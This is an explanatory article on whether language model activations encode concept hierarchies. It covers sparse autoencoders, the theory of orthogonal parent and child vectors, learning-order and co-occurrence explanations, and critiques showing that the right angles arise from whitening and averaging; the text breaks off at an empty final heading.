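# Concept hierarchies in language model activations, and residual quantization autoencoders for finding them

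## Activations, features and what a hierarchy of concepts means

A concept hierarchy arranges concepts from general to specific, such as animal, dog and corgi. Language models learn from text written by people who sort the world this way, so their internal states may be organized the same way. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, want to know whether this hierarchy exists and whether an automatic method can find it without being given the categories. Their standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks an internal state into a flat list of components. Some newer tools work from coarse to fine. One family uses residual quantization, which approximates a vector with the nearest entry in a learned list, then repeats the procedure on the difference between the two.

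### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, called an activation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies open models whose activations are each roughly 3,000 to 5,000 numbers long.

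Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, an idea that a course page of the Bau Lab traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A set of notes on that paper, *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), gives one block of the computation as two additions:

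x₁ = x₀ + Σ h(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Here each h is an attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token separately. Each step adds its output to the activation, so the activation at a late layer is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs. A single vector may therefore combine a word's identity, its grammatical role and the kind of thing it names, which interpretability researchers want to separate.

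### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text mentions a dog". The usual starting assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own fixed direction in activation space, and that an activation is approximately the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues give a reason to expect this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but not if it is encoded in a more complicated way.

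The assumption that features are single directions has weaknesses. Elhage and colleagues could not find a satisfactory definition of "feature", so they used a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Most work on hierarchy still treats features as directions.

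A toy model with activations only three numbers long makes the idea concrete. It knows four things:

| Concept | Activation | Parent | Offset from parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (4, 1, 0) | animal (4, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| cat | (4, −1, 0) | animal (4, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| car | (−4, 0, 1) | vehicle (−4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| truck | (−4, 0, −1) | vehicle (−4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |

The vector for animal is the average of dog and cat, and the vector for vehicle is the average of car and truck. Dog lies at distance 2 from cat and about 8.1 from car. The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles and accounts for 16/17, or about 94%, of each concept's squared length. The second coordinate separates dog from cat and is zero for vehicles, and the third separates car from truck and is zero for animals. Real activations are much messier, and researchers don't start with axes that line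 up with the categories.

### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than its activations have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks fit them in by using directions that are almost perpendicular, whose possible number grows exponentially with n. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, this interference is rare enough for the network to tolerate.

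"Toy Models of Superposition" trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of superposition with two conditions: each feature direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a stated accuracy. Its simplest example stores two independent features, each present with probability p, in one number h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It makes errors only when both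 features are present. It recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05, while the best linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear classifier fitted to activations) can therefore miss a concept that is present.

The toy model of animals and vehicles also uses superposition. It fits six features into three dimensions by putting animal opposite vehicle, dog opposite cat and car opposite truck. The ReLU decoder makes no errors here because no example is both a dog and a cat. Two siblings that exclude each other can share an axis in this way.

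### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained model nobody knows the feature directions, so they have to come from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as an encoder and a decoder:

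z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder turns the activation x into a long list z of nonnegative numbers, one for each latent, as the units of the autoencoder are called. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are learned constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

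L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of those activations to zero.

Suppose a dictionary for the toy model holds six unit-length directions, a positive and a negative one along each axis, and that all the constants are zero. The dog vector (4, 1, 0) then activates the animal latent at 4 and the dog latent at 1, and the decoder returns (4, 1, 0) exactly. With λ = 0.5, however, the loss is lowest when the two activations are 3.75 and 0.75. The penalty shrinks every active latent below its true value, and Gao and colleagues cite this bias as a drawback of the penalty.

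They use a top-k rule instead. The encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. With k = 2, the toy dictionary reconstructs dog perfectly. With k = 1, it keeps only the animal latent and returns (4, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes the rule by fixing the total number of active latents across a batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

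In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. Even at that size, the reconstruction loses a good deal. When it replaced the real activation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

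A low reconstruction error also would not show that the latents mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation by placing latents densely throughout the space, without revealing any structure. Bricken and colleagues worried that a very powerful decomposition method might find features that the model itself cannot access, which was one reason they chose an encoder about as simple as the model's own layers. The same concern applies equally to any method that takes several steps to analyse an activation that the next layer processes in one.

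### Parents and children

An unordered list of 16 million latents is too long for anyone to read through. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a decomposition would let people monitor a network for a chosen feature, but if a broad concept is spread over hundreds of narrow latents, someone watching only a handful will miss most of its appearances. It is also hard to steer a model this way. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* that changing a model's behaviour through a flat dictionary means finding and adjusting many latents at once. With a hierarchy, a person could start from "animal" and move to narrower concepts only as far as the task requires.

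Concept p is a parent of concept c if c implies p, meaning that p applies whenever c does. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs it covers, so a child is a subset of its parent, as mammals are of animals. The implication runs only one way. Every dog is an animal, but if the four toy concepts are equally common, only half of the animals are dogs. Grandien and colleagues also let a child have several parents, so the hierarchy need not be a tree. Location hierarchies fit the definition, since being in Osaka implies being in Japan, but part-whole hierarchies don't, since a wheel is part of a car but is not a car.

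The definition suggests that the vector for a specific concept is the vector for a more general concept plus an offset. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) reason that an activation which encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Following earlier work by Park and colleagues, they treat the corgi vector as the dog vector plus an offset for "corgi, given that it is a dog". In the toy model, the dog vector is likewise the animal vector plus (0, 1, 0).

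Grandien and colleagues measure implication between latents as the share of inputs activating the child latent that also activate the parent. This share should be close to 1. An ordinary SAE can fail this test even when the concepts are perfectly nested, because a child latent may activate in place of its parent on some inputs (feature absorption), or a larger dictionary may divide the parent into narrower latents (feature splitting).

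Two latents can meet this condition without being related in meaning. For example, a latent that fired on every token would count as a parent of all the others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports unrelated pairs that meet the condition. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They matched each latent with the narrowest other latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens, and 87% of the children were matched with a very broad parent. When the parent was specific, firing on under 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs did link a general term to a narrower one, such as news media to Reuters. Implication is therefore necessary for a hierarchy of meaning, but the content of the latents also has to be checked.

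### Three claims about nesting

Discussions of hierarchy in language models often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The world's concepts are nested. A taxonomy or a dictionary is enough to establish this fact about categories, but nothing about any model follows from it.

**The geometry of activations reflects the nesting.** This is true in the toy model, where siblings sit close together and the widest gap is between animals and vehicles. The claim concerns only where vectors lie, and fairly simple processes can make it true. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a coarse-to-fine arrangement from how often words appear near one another, and finds it both in large language models and in word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. Since word2vec has no later layers that could use the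 arrangement, finding the same geometry in a language model does not show that the model uses it.

SAEs can show apparent nesting even when the categories have none. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points whose labels contained no parents or children. The regions they derived for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. SAEs can also lose nesting that the labels do have. On a spelling task for Gemma-2-2B, where the labels nest exactly (words beginning "st" are a subset of words beginning "s"), the latents matched to the labels kept the strict nesting in only 0.8% of 58,104 pairs. Spelling is a narrow test, and it tested the SAE dictionaries, so the result doesn't show what the activations themselves contain.

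Testing whether a model computes with the hierarchy requires editing its activations and checking whether its output changes. Sakata and colleagues therefore score accuracy and causality separately. Accuracy measures how often a child's activation points to the right parent, while causality measures whether an edit to the activation changes the output. For example, they take the activation for "Paris" in "Paris is part of", subtract a direction for "part of France", add one for "part of Germany", and check whether the model now gives Germany a higher probability than France. The two scores can differ widely. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 on accuracy and 0.65 on causality, while the larger Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. A low causality score may only mean that the edit missed the right direction, but the accuracy score could not have been used to predict whether the edit would work.

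Even a successful edit that moves Paris from France to Germany doesn't fully show that a model computes with the hierarchy, because it only swaps one parent for another at the same level. Such a model should also apply what follows from the new parent. For example, adding (−8, 0, 0) to the toy model's dog gives (−4, 1, 0), a vehicle with a dog's offset. A model that computes with the hierarchy should then treat the result as a vehicle in general, with wheels and a top speed.

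Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale that makes these gaps easier to see. The lowest level is a decoder that predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activation. The next three are reading the feature accurately, identifying its direction, and replacing the activation with a reconstruction without disturbing the model's behaviour. The fifth is an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed route, and the sixth is an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Most evidence about geometry belongs to the lower half of the scale, while the claim about computation needs evidence at the top two levels.

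### Depth in the tree and depth in the network

The levels of a concept hierarchy need not match the order of the layers. Some models may represent a broad concept such as "animal" in one layer and a narrower one such as "dog" in a later layer, but none of the three claims requires this. All six vectors in the toy model belong to one layer. Sakata and colleagues use "depth" for the level in the concept tree, so that Japan to Eastern Asia is one step and Eastern Asia to Asia another, and they fit a separate linear map for each step, whatever layer the activations come from. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) looks for parents and children inside a single layer, by factorising its MLP activations and then factorising the result again. Its examples of broad features with narrower ones beneath them come from layer 0, the first in the network.

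## Theory: why training could produce a hierarchical geometry

A language model is trained to predict the next token, without any explicit objective to learn categories. If the geometry of its activations still reflects a concept hierarchy, the cause must lie in the prediction task, the learning process or the text. One explanation starts from how a concept's vector should affect the model's output. An older one, from work on much simpler networks, starts from how fast a network learns different distinctions. The most recent relies only on counts of how often words appear near each other.

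### Concept vectors that change one thing at a time

The most explicit derivation comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of the model, where an activation becomes a prediction. The model holds one fixed vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. It combines these with λ(x), the final activation for the text x:

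P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It cancels when we divide one token's probability by another's, so the ratio of P(dog) to P(cat) is exp(λ·(γ(dog) − γ(cat))). The derivation depends on ratios like this one.

Angles between these vectors mean nothing yet, because many different geometries give the same predictions. Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector γ₀, and set

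g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹λ(x)

The new dot product ℓ·g equals the old one minus λ·γ₀, which is the same for every token and cancels. Changing A can therefore turn a right angle into almost any other angle without changing any predictions, so a claim about right angles needs a rule for choosing A. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes a "causal inner product" that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, such as the language of a word and the sex of the person it names. In practice, the paper estimates A by whitening, which rescales the space until the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in all directions. Activations and token vectors can then be placed in one space that uses the ordinary dot product.

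Park and colleagues identify a concept with the set of tokens that have it, so a child's tokens are a subset of its parent's. They require that adding a concept's vector to an activation make the concept more probable and change nothing else, including the balance among the concept's children. Adding "animal" should make animals likelier without favouring dogs over cats. The right angle follows in a few steps:

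1. Adding α times the animal vector a multiplies the ratio of dog to cat by exp(α a·(g(dog) − g(cat))). The ratio stays put only if a·g(dog) = a·g(cat), so every animal token must have the same dot product with a. Non-animals must also share one value, and a suitable choice of γ₀ makes it zero.
2. This shared score gives the vector a length, which a bare direction lacks. Scale a so that a·g(y) = ‖a‖² for every animal token y.
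3. Suppose the dog vector d is an average of the vectors of dog tokens. Each of them scores ‖a‖² against a, so their average does too, and a·d = ‖a‖².
4. Therefore a·(d − a) = 0. The parent is perpendicular to the difference between child and parent.

Step 3 simplifies by treating a concept's vector as an average of token vectors. A child's vector contains its parent's vector, so the two are not perpendicular. Park and colleagues' theorem also says that the difference between two children's vectors is perpendicular to the parent's vector, and to the difference between the parent's vector and that of one of the parent's siblings.

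The toy model of four concepts passes these tests. The animal vector (4, 0, 0) is perpendicular to dog's offset (0, 1, 0), and dog minus cat, (0, 2, 0), is perpendicular to animal minus vehicle, (8, 0, 0). Dog and cat both have a dot product of 16 with the animal vector, which equals its squared length. But car and truck have a dot product of −16 with it, where the theory requires zero. Moving the origin to fix this for animal makes it worse for vehicle, because the toy model puts both on one axis. The exact theory needs a separate dimension for each, so it is hard to reconcile with superposition.

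### Why a right angle is weak evidence

The toy model would also produce right angles for meaningless categories. If dog is grouped with truck, their average is (0, 0.5, −0.5), dog minus that average is (4, 0.5, 0.5), and the dot product of the two is again zero. The same is true of any two vectors of equal length if the "parent" is their average. In larger groups the right angle isn't guaranteed, but it holds approximately for nearly perpendicular token vectors of similar length, which are common in high-dimensional spaces.

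Park acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that set inclusion alone yields orthogonality. He addressed this by estimating the vectors from split data, so that parent and child no longer automatically share tokens. The real vectors then stayed orthogonal, but vectors shuffled among the words did not. The parent vector's length also helps distinguish a real parent from an invented one. In the toy model, animal accounts for 94% of dog's squared length, while the invented parent of dog and truck accounts for 3%.

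Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025), in their slides on the same paper, give a prediction that is easier to refute. A token's score against a concept vector, divided by that vector's squared length, should be 1 for every token that has the concept. If this holds for animal words not used to estimate the animal vector, the vector has captured something general. The exact theory treats all members of a category as equal members, so it would be wrong if "penguin" scored well below "sparrow" against the bird vector. It would also be wrong if adding the animal vector changed the relative odds of dogs and cats.

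The theory also predicts that the vectors of siblings are the corners of a simplex, which is a segment for two siblings, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Suppose the toy model learned "horse" at (4, 0, 0), halfway between dog and cat. Its dot product with any activation would be the average of theirs, so the model could never rate a horse as the most likely animal. To give k siblings any relative probabilities, a model needs k − 1 independent directions among them, and k points with that many independent differences form a simplex, though its sides needn't be equal. This prediction is easy to satisfy, because a handful of random vectors in thousands of dimensions also forms a simplex. Park describes the contribution as giving concept vectors a magnitude, rather than this prediction.

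All of this concerns the model's output. Park and colleagues say they do not address its internal structure, although they hope the output geometry will help explain it. Their measurements, on more than 900 concepts from WordNet (a database that links English words by "is a kind of" relations), also use token vectors. An activation in a middle layer passes through more layers before it affects any probability, so the derivation does not imply the same right angles there.

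### Broad distinctions are learned first

Park and colleagues describe an ideal concept vector but don't explain how training would produce it. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the training process exactly for a very simple network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to output the item's properties, such as "can fly". It multiplies the input by two weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, but using two changes the course of learning.

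The solution splits the correlations between items and properties into independent patterns, called modes, by a singular value decomposition. Each mode links a contrast among items to the properties that go with it, and its singular value s measures its strength. If the weights start small, the learning rate is low and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network's version of each mode grows as

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

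where a₀ is its starting value and τ sets the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped and takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀) to complete, so strong modes finish first.

Take dog, cat, car and truck again, but let their lists of properties have a similarity of 0.6 within a pair and 0.1 across pairs, with 1 for each item compared with itself. This 4 × 4 table of similarities has four eigenvectors, patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them:

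| Eigenvalue | Dog | Cat | Car | Truck | What the pattern separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nothing: it is what all four share |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | Animals from vehicles |
| 0.4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Dog from cat |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Car from truck |

The dog row gives 1 + 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.4 for the pattern that separates the pairs, and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the pattern that separates dog from cat.

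The singular values are the square roots of these numbers, up to a common factor. They are about 1.18 for animals against vehicles and 0.63 for dog against cat. If both modes start at 0.001, then at time 4τ the network has learned 92% of the broad distinction but only 20% of the fine one. A network with a single weight matrix learns every mode at the same relative pace, so it doesn't learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

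The order depends on the similarity w within pairs and the similarity b across them. The broad distinction has eigenvalue 1 + w − 2b and each fine one has 1 − w, so the broad one is stronger exactly when w is greater than b. Saxe and colleagues show that strongly contrasting siblings can reverse the order. For example, with w = −0.2 and b = 0, the fine distinctions have eigenvalue 1.2 and the broad one has 0.8. Properties that cut across the taxonomy, such as male and female, add modes that belong to no branch of the tree.

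Learning speed also shapes the final geometry. An item's coordinate on a mode's axis in the hidden layer is the item's entry in that mode's pattern times the square root of the mode's learned strength. In the example, the squared coordinates of all four items add up to 1.18 on the axis separating animals from vehicles and 0.63 on the axis separating dog from cat. This formula depends on training starting from small weights. When Saxe and colleagues started two networks from large random weights, both learned the same mapping from items to properties but arranged the items differently in their hidden layers, so learning the correct mapping does not by itself produce a hierarchical arrangement.

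Saxe and colleagues' account also differs from Park and colleagues' in how it treats typical members. In the linear network, the most typical birds lie farthest along the axis that separates birds from fish, so membership comes in degrees. In Park and colleagues' ideal geometry, all birds lie equally far along the bird direction. Both accounts could hold, since they apply to different vectors in different networks, but measuring how much a category's members vary along its direction would provide evidence about both.

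Checkpoints saved during training could be used to test the predicted order of learning. If the broad split has the larger singular value in the training data, animals should separate from vehicles before dogs separate from cats. A network that first learned the distinctions with smaller singular values would contradict the theory. However, the theory would need substantial extension to cover a language model, because the linear network is given each item's properties as labels and cannot make its answer depend on context.

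### Geometry from word co-occurrence

Nobody gives a language model a list of properties for each word, but text contains a substitute: the company that words keep. Nava and Wyart's May 2026 paper, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derives a similar coarse-to-fine order from it. For words i and j, let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that they appear near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their individual probabilities. The derivation uses

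Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 for words that appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. Earlier work had shown that word2vec in effect keeps the leading eigenvectors of M, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

Nava and Wyart assume that, apart from noise, M depends only on the number of steps d between two words in the WordNet hierarchy, and that it is positive and shrinks as d grows. On English Wikipedia, the average M fits the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d). By that curve, a word and its immediate parent appear together about 1.8 times as often as chance, words two steps apart about 1.2 times, and words four steps apart hardly more often than chance.

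The prediction follows from symmetry. In one balanced tree, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If only distance matters, swapping "bird" and "fish" leaves M unchanged. Each eigenvector can then be chosen either to depend only on depth in the tree or to take opposite signs on the two sides of one split. Broader splits get larger leading eigenvalues, because the block of numbers for a taller subtree contains the block for a shorter one in its corner, and enlarging such a block can't lower its top eigenvalue. With the fitted curve, the largest eigenvalues for these seven words are about 3.47 for what all seven share, 2.71 for plants against animals, and 1.80 each for bird against fish and flower against tree. The order matches the four-item example.

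To test this, Nava and Wyart counted how often words appear within 16 words of each other on Wikipedia, giving nearer pairs more weight. They kept 11,735 words that had one dominant meaning and were a single token in Google's Gemma 2B. They sampled up to 5,000 balanced trees of 15 words beneath each of 21 root concepts, and compared the leading eigenvectors of the real vectors with the predicted eigenvectors. Their summary score is 0 for chance overlap and 7 for a perfect match.

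Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors scored consistently above a baseline that shuffled vectors among words. They also beat a stricter baseline that shuffled only the 15 vectors within each tree. Using trees of seven words made 144 root concepts available, and the scores beat the stricter baseline for most of them. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec-style vectors directly from M, so those vectors could only show that noise in real text doesn't hide the pattern.

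Nava and Wyart then ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built from the fitted curve alone, with no language model involved. The difference between child and parent was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, while randomly assigned parents gave clearly different angles. The angles varied more than in Gemma and were not exactly right angles even without noise, but the pattern appeared even though the vectors were not used for any task.

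The evidence is weaker for activations. Nava and Wyart gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal" and took the residual stream from the middle layer. The match was still above the baselines but much weaker. This test may understate how much of the structure the models have, because it used a single untuned layer and prompts without context. The theory also does not account for context, and the filtering removed ambiguous words, for which a language model's activations differ most from a fixed vector per word.

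The theory would be wrong if, in text that meets its assumptions, the leading eigenvectors separated sparrows from robins before they separated animals from plants. A stricter test would use a corpus whose co-occurrences conflict with the taxonomy, for instance one that always mentions dogs with cars and cats with trucks. The geometry should then match the co-occurrences, with dogs close to cars.

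### What follows if co-occurrence is enough

If word counts can produce both the coarse-to-fine order and the near-right angles, Park and colleagues' desired behaviour is no longer needed to explain them. The geometry would still carry information about the hierarchy, since people mention birds near other animals partly because birds are animals. But, as with word2vec, we learn little about how the model reasons from finding it. Nava and Wyart conclude that the organization may be useful for function without being driven by it.

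A hierarchical geometry that comes only from similarities in the data can still affect how a network generalizes. Saxe and colleagues show this by training their linear network to assign a new property to one familiar item. If training adjusts only the weights from the hidden layer to that property, the network extends the property to other items in proportion to how similar their hidden vectors are to that of the first item. In the four-item example, a network trained to assign the property to dogs also assigns it to cats at a strength of 0.33 and to cars at 0.04.

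Words invented in the prompt, which have no co-occurrence record in the training text, could help show whether a transformer does the same. For example, a prompt could state that a "blick" is a kind of bird. If the activation for "blick" then moved towards the model's activations for birds, and the model applied facts about birds that the prompt never mentioned, a fixed table of word counts could not explain the result. If the activation merely resembled those of the surrounding words, the co-occurrence account would be harder to dismiss.

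## Measurements: do trained models show the predicted geometry?

The predicted right angles and shared scores concern the vectors a model stores for its vocabulary, so researchers can check them without running any text through the model. Park and colleagues did this for two open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Most of their reported results come from Gemma-2B, which stores 2,048 numbers for each of its 256,000 tokens. They describe the LLaMA-3 results as largely analogous. Their method works only at the model's output. For the middle layers, the main evidence comes from Sakata and colleagues, who used a different method.

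### From WordNet entries to concept vectors

WordNet groups synonyms into entries and places each entry under a broader one. Park and colleagues treated each entry as a concept and assigned it every word in the entries below it, so "dog" belongs to both mammal and animal. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, and kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

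They then whitened the token vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − γ̄)

Here γ̄ is the average token vector and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the whole vocabulary. After this step, the average squared length of a token vector is 2,048, the number of dimensions. The right angles did not appear when the vectors were centred but not whitened.

The obvious vector for "animal" is the average of the animal words' vectors. Park and colleagues instead used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which favours directions on which the members agree. With μ for the average of a concept's words and C for their covariance, the concept vector v is

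u = C⁻¹μ / ‖C⁻¹μ‖, v = (u·μ)u

Suppose a concept has two words, at (2, 3) and (2, −1), with an average of (2, 1). The words have the same first coordinate but different second coordinates, so the method turns the average almost entirely onto the first axis, giving v ≈ (2, 0). A word's score is its dot product with the concept vector, divided by that vector's squared length. If the concept vector is the plain average, the two words score 1.4 and 0.6. If it is v, they both score about 1. A concept has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so C has no ordinary inverse. Park and colleagues therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard correction that makes the estimate stable.

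### Scores on held-out words

In the theory, every word that has the concept scores exactly 1 and every other word scores 0. Park and colleagues expected the scores in trained models only to cluster around those two values.

Park and colleagues tested this prediction by building each vector from 70% of the concept's words and scoring the remaining 30%. They needed held-out words because any 50 linearly independent vectors in 2,048 dimensions have equal scores along some direction, even if the words have nothing in common. For most noun concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the held-out scores fell to about 0. Results for verbs were similar.

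This is their most convincing measurement, because a vector built from some animal words picked out other animal words. But the split may leak, because the word lists contain several forms of each word and Park and colleagues do not mention keeping them on the same side. If "dog" helps build a vector and "Dogs" is held out, "Dogs" may score well only because it resembles "dog". The shuffled comparison would not reveal this, since shuffling also breaks that resemblance.

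A rough calculation shows how much the leak could matter. Suppose a meaningless category contains unrelated words, each with four forms whose vectors share half of their squared length. If the concept vector is a simple average of a random 70% of the tokens, the held-out tokens score about 0.5. Even if the four forms had identical vectors, the score would be only about 0.68. The leak could therefore inflate the scores considerably, but it probably couldn't produce scores near 1 by itself. Holding out all the forms of a word together would prevent the leak.

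### Siblings are similar, which the exact theory does not predict

Park and colleagues also compared the cosine similarity of every pair of noun concepts with the distance between them in WordNet. Nearby concepts had similar vectors. Parents and children share words, so their vectors would be similar in any case, and they stayed similar after shuffling. Siblings such as mammal and bird share few or no words. Their vectors were similar in the real model but nearly perpendicular after shuffling, so shared words can't explain their similarity.

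They present the positive similarity between the mammal and bird vectors as a success for the theory, because both should contain the animal vector. But the theory also predicts that every non-member of a concept scores 0 on its vector, so bird words should score 0 on the mammal vector. They describe their concept vectors as close to averages of the member words. If so, the positive similarity means that bird words score above 0 on the mammal vector, at least on average. Their test of non-members would not have shown this, because it used random words, few of which name animals.

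The measurements fit a graded geometry better than the exact one. Birds seem to lie partway towards mammals, as we would expect if related words simply have related vectors. This agrees with *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, which concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

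### The random-grouping objection

The theory's most distinctive prediction was that a parent's vector is at a right angle to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. Park and colleagues found cosines close to 0 between the two across the noun hierarchy. When they replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept, the cosines moved far from 0.

This comparison is easy to pass because a random parent fails the test automatically. Suppose c and r are unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length. The difference c − r contains a full copy of −r, so its cosine with r is −0.71. The random parent's failure is therefore weak evidence that the real parent passes because of its meaning.

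In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the original code on categories that should not show the pattern. One dataset had five nonsense categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects. These categories showed nearly the same right angles as the animal categories, and they formed simplices too. The animal categories also produced both patterns when random vectors replaced Gemma's token vectors. They concluded that the results follow trivially from whitening and the number of dimensions.

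A short derivation shows why. Suppose n tokens have orthonormal vectors e₁, …, eₙ, so each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. Let the parent vector m be the average of all n, and let the child vector s be the average of any k of them.

1. Each token has the same dot product with the parent: eᵢ·m = 1/n, because only one of the n terms in m is not perpendicular to eᵢ.
2. The parent is an average of these tokens, so m·m = 1/n.
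3. The child is also an average of tokens with that dot product, so s·m = 1/n.
4. Therefore (s − m)·m = 1/n − 1/n = 0.

The argument doesn't depend on what the words mean. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in an appendix, with a "child" made of dog, sandwich and running and a "parent" that adds France, scientist and diamond. If the word vectors are orthonormal, the parent's dot products with itself and with the child are both 1/6, so the parent is exactly perpendicular to the difference between the child and the parent. The parent is also perpendicular to the difference between any two of its children, since both have the same dot product with it.

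The result depends on using averages, but a worked example in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses sums. It defines an invented concept, "blegg", as a + b + c and one of its children as a, and states that the right angle holds. With sums, the dot product is 1 − 3 = −2. Dividing the parent by three gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the error doesn't affect the objection.

Gemma's 256,000 token vectors can't all be perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. But the cosine between two random vectors in that space has a standard deviation of only 1/√2048, or about 0.022, so the derivation holds approximately for most arbitrary groups of words.

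Golechha and colleagues' other dataset, which sorts emotion words into categories such as joy and sadness, is less damaging to Park and colleagues' theory. The theory gives every non-member of a category a score of zero on that category's vector, whether it is an opposite or unrelated. It represents the opposition between joy and sadness by the difference between their vectors. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to score below zero on the sadness vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but found them spread around zero. The result does support their practical complaint that, in this space, subtracting sadness doesn't push a model towards joy any more than towards an unrelated concept such as furniture.

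### What the objection explains

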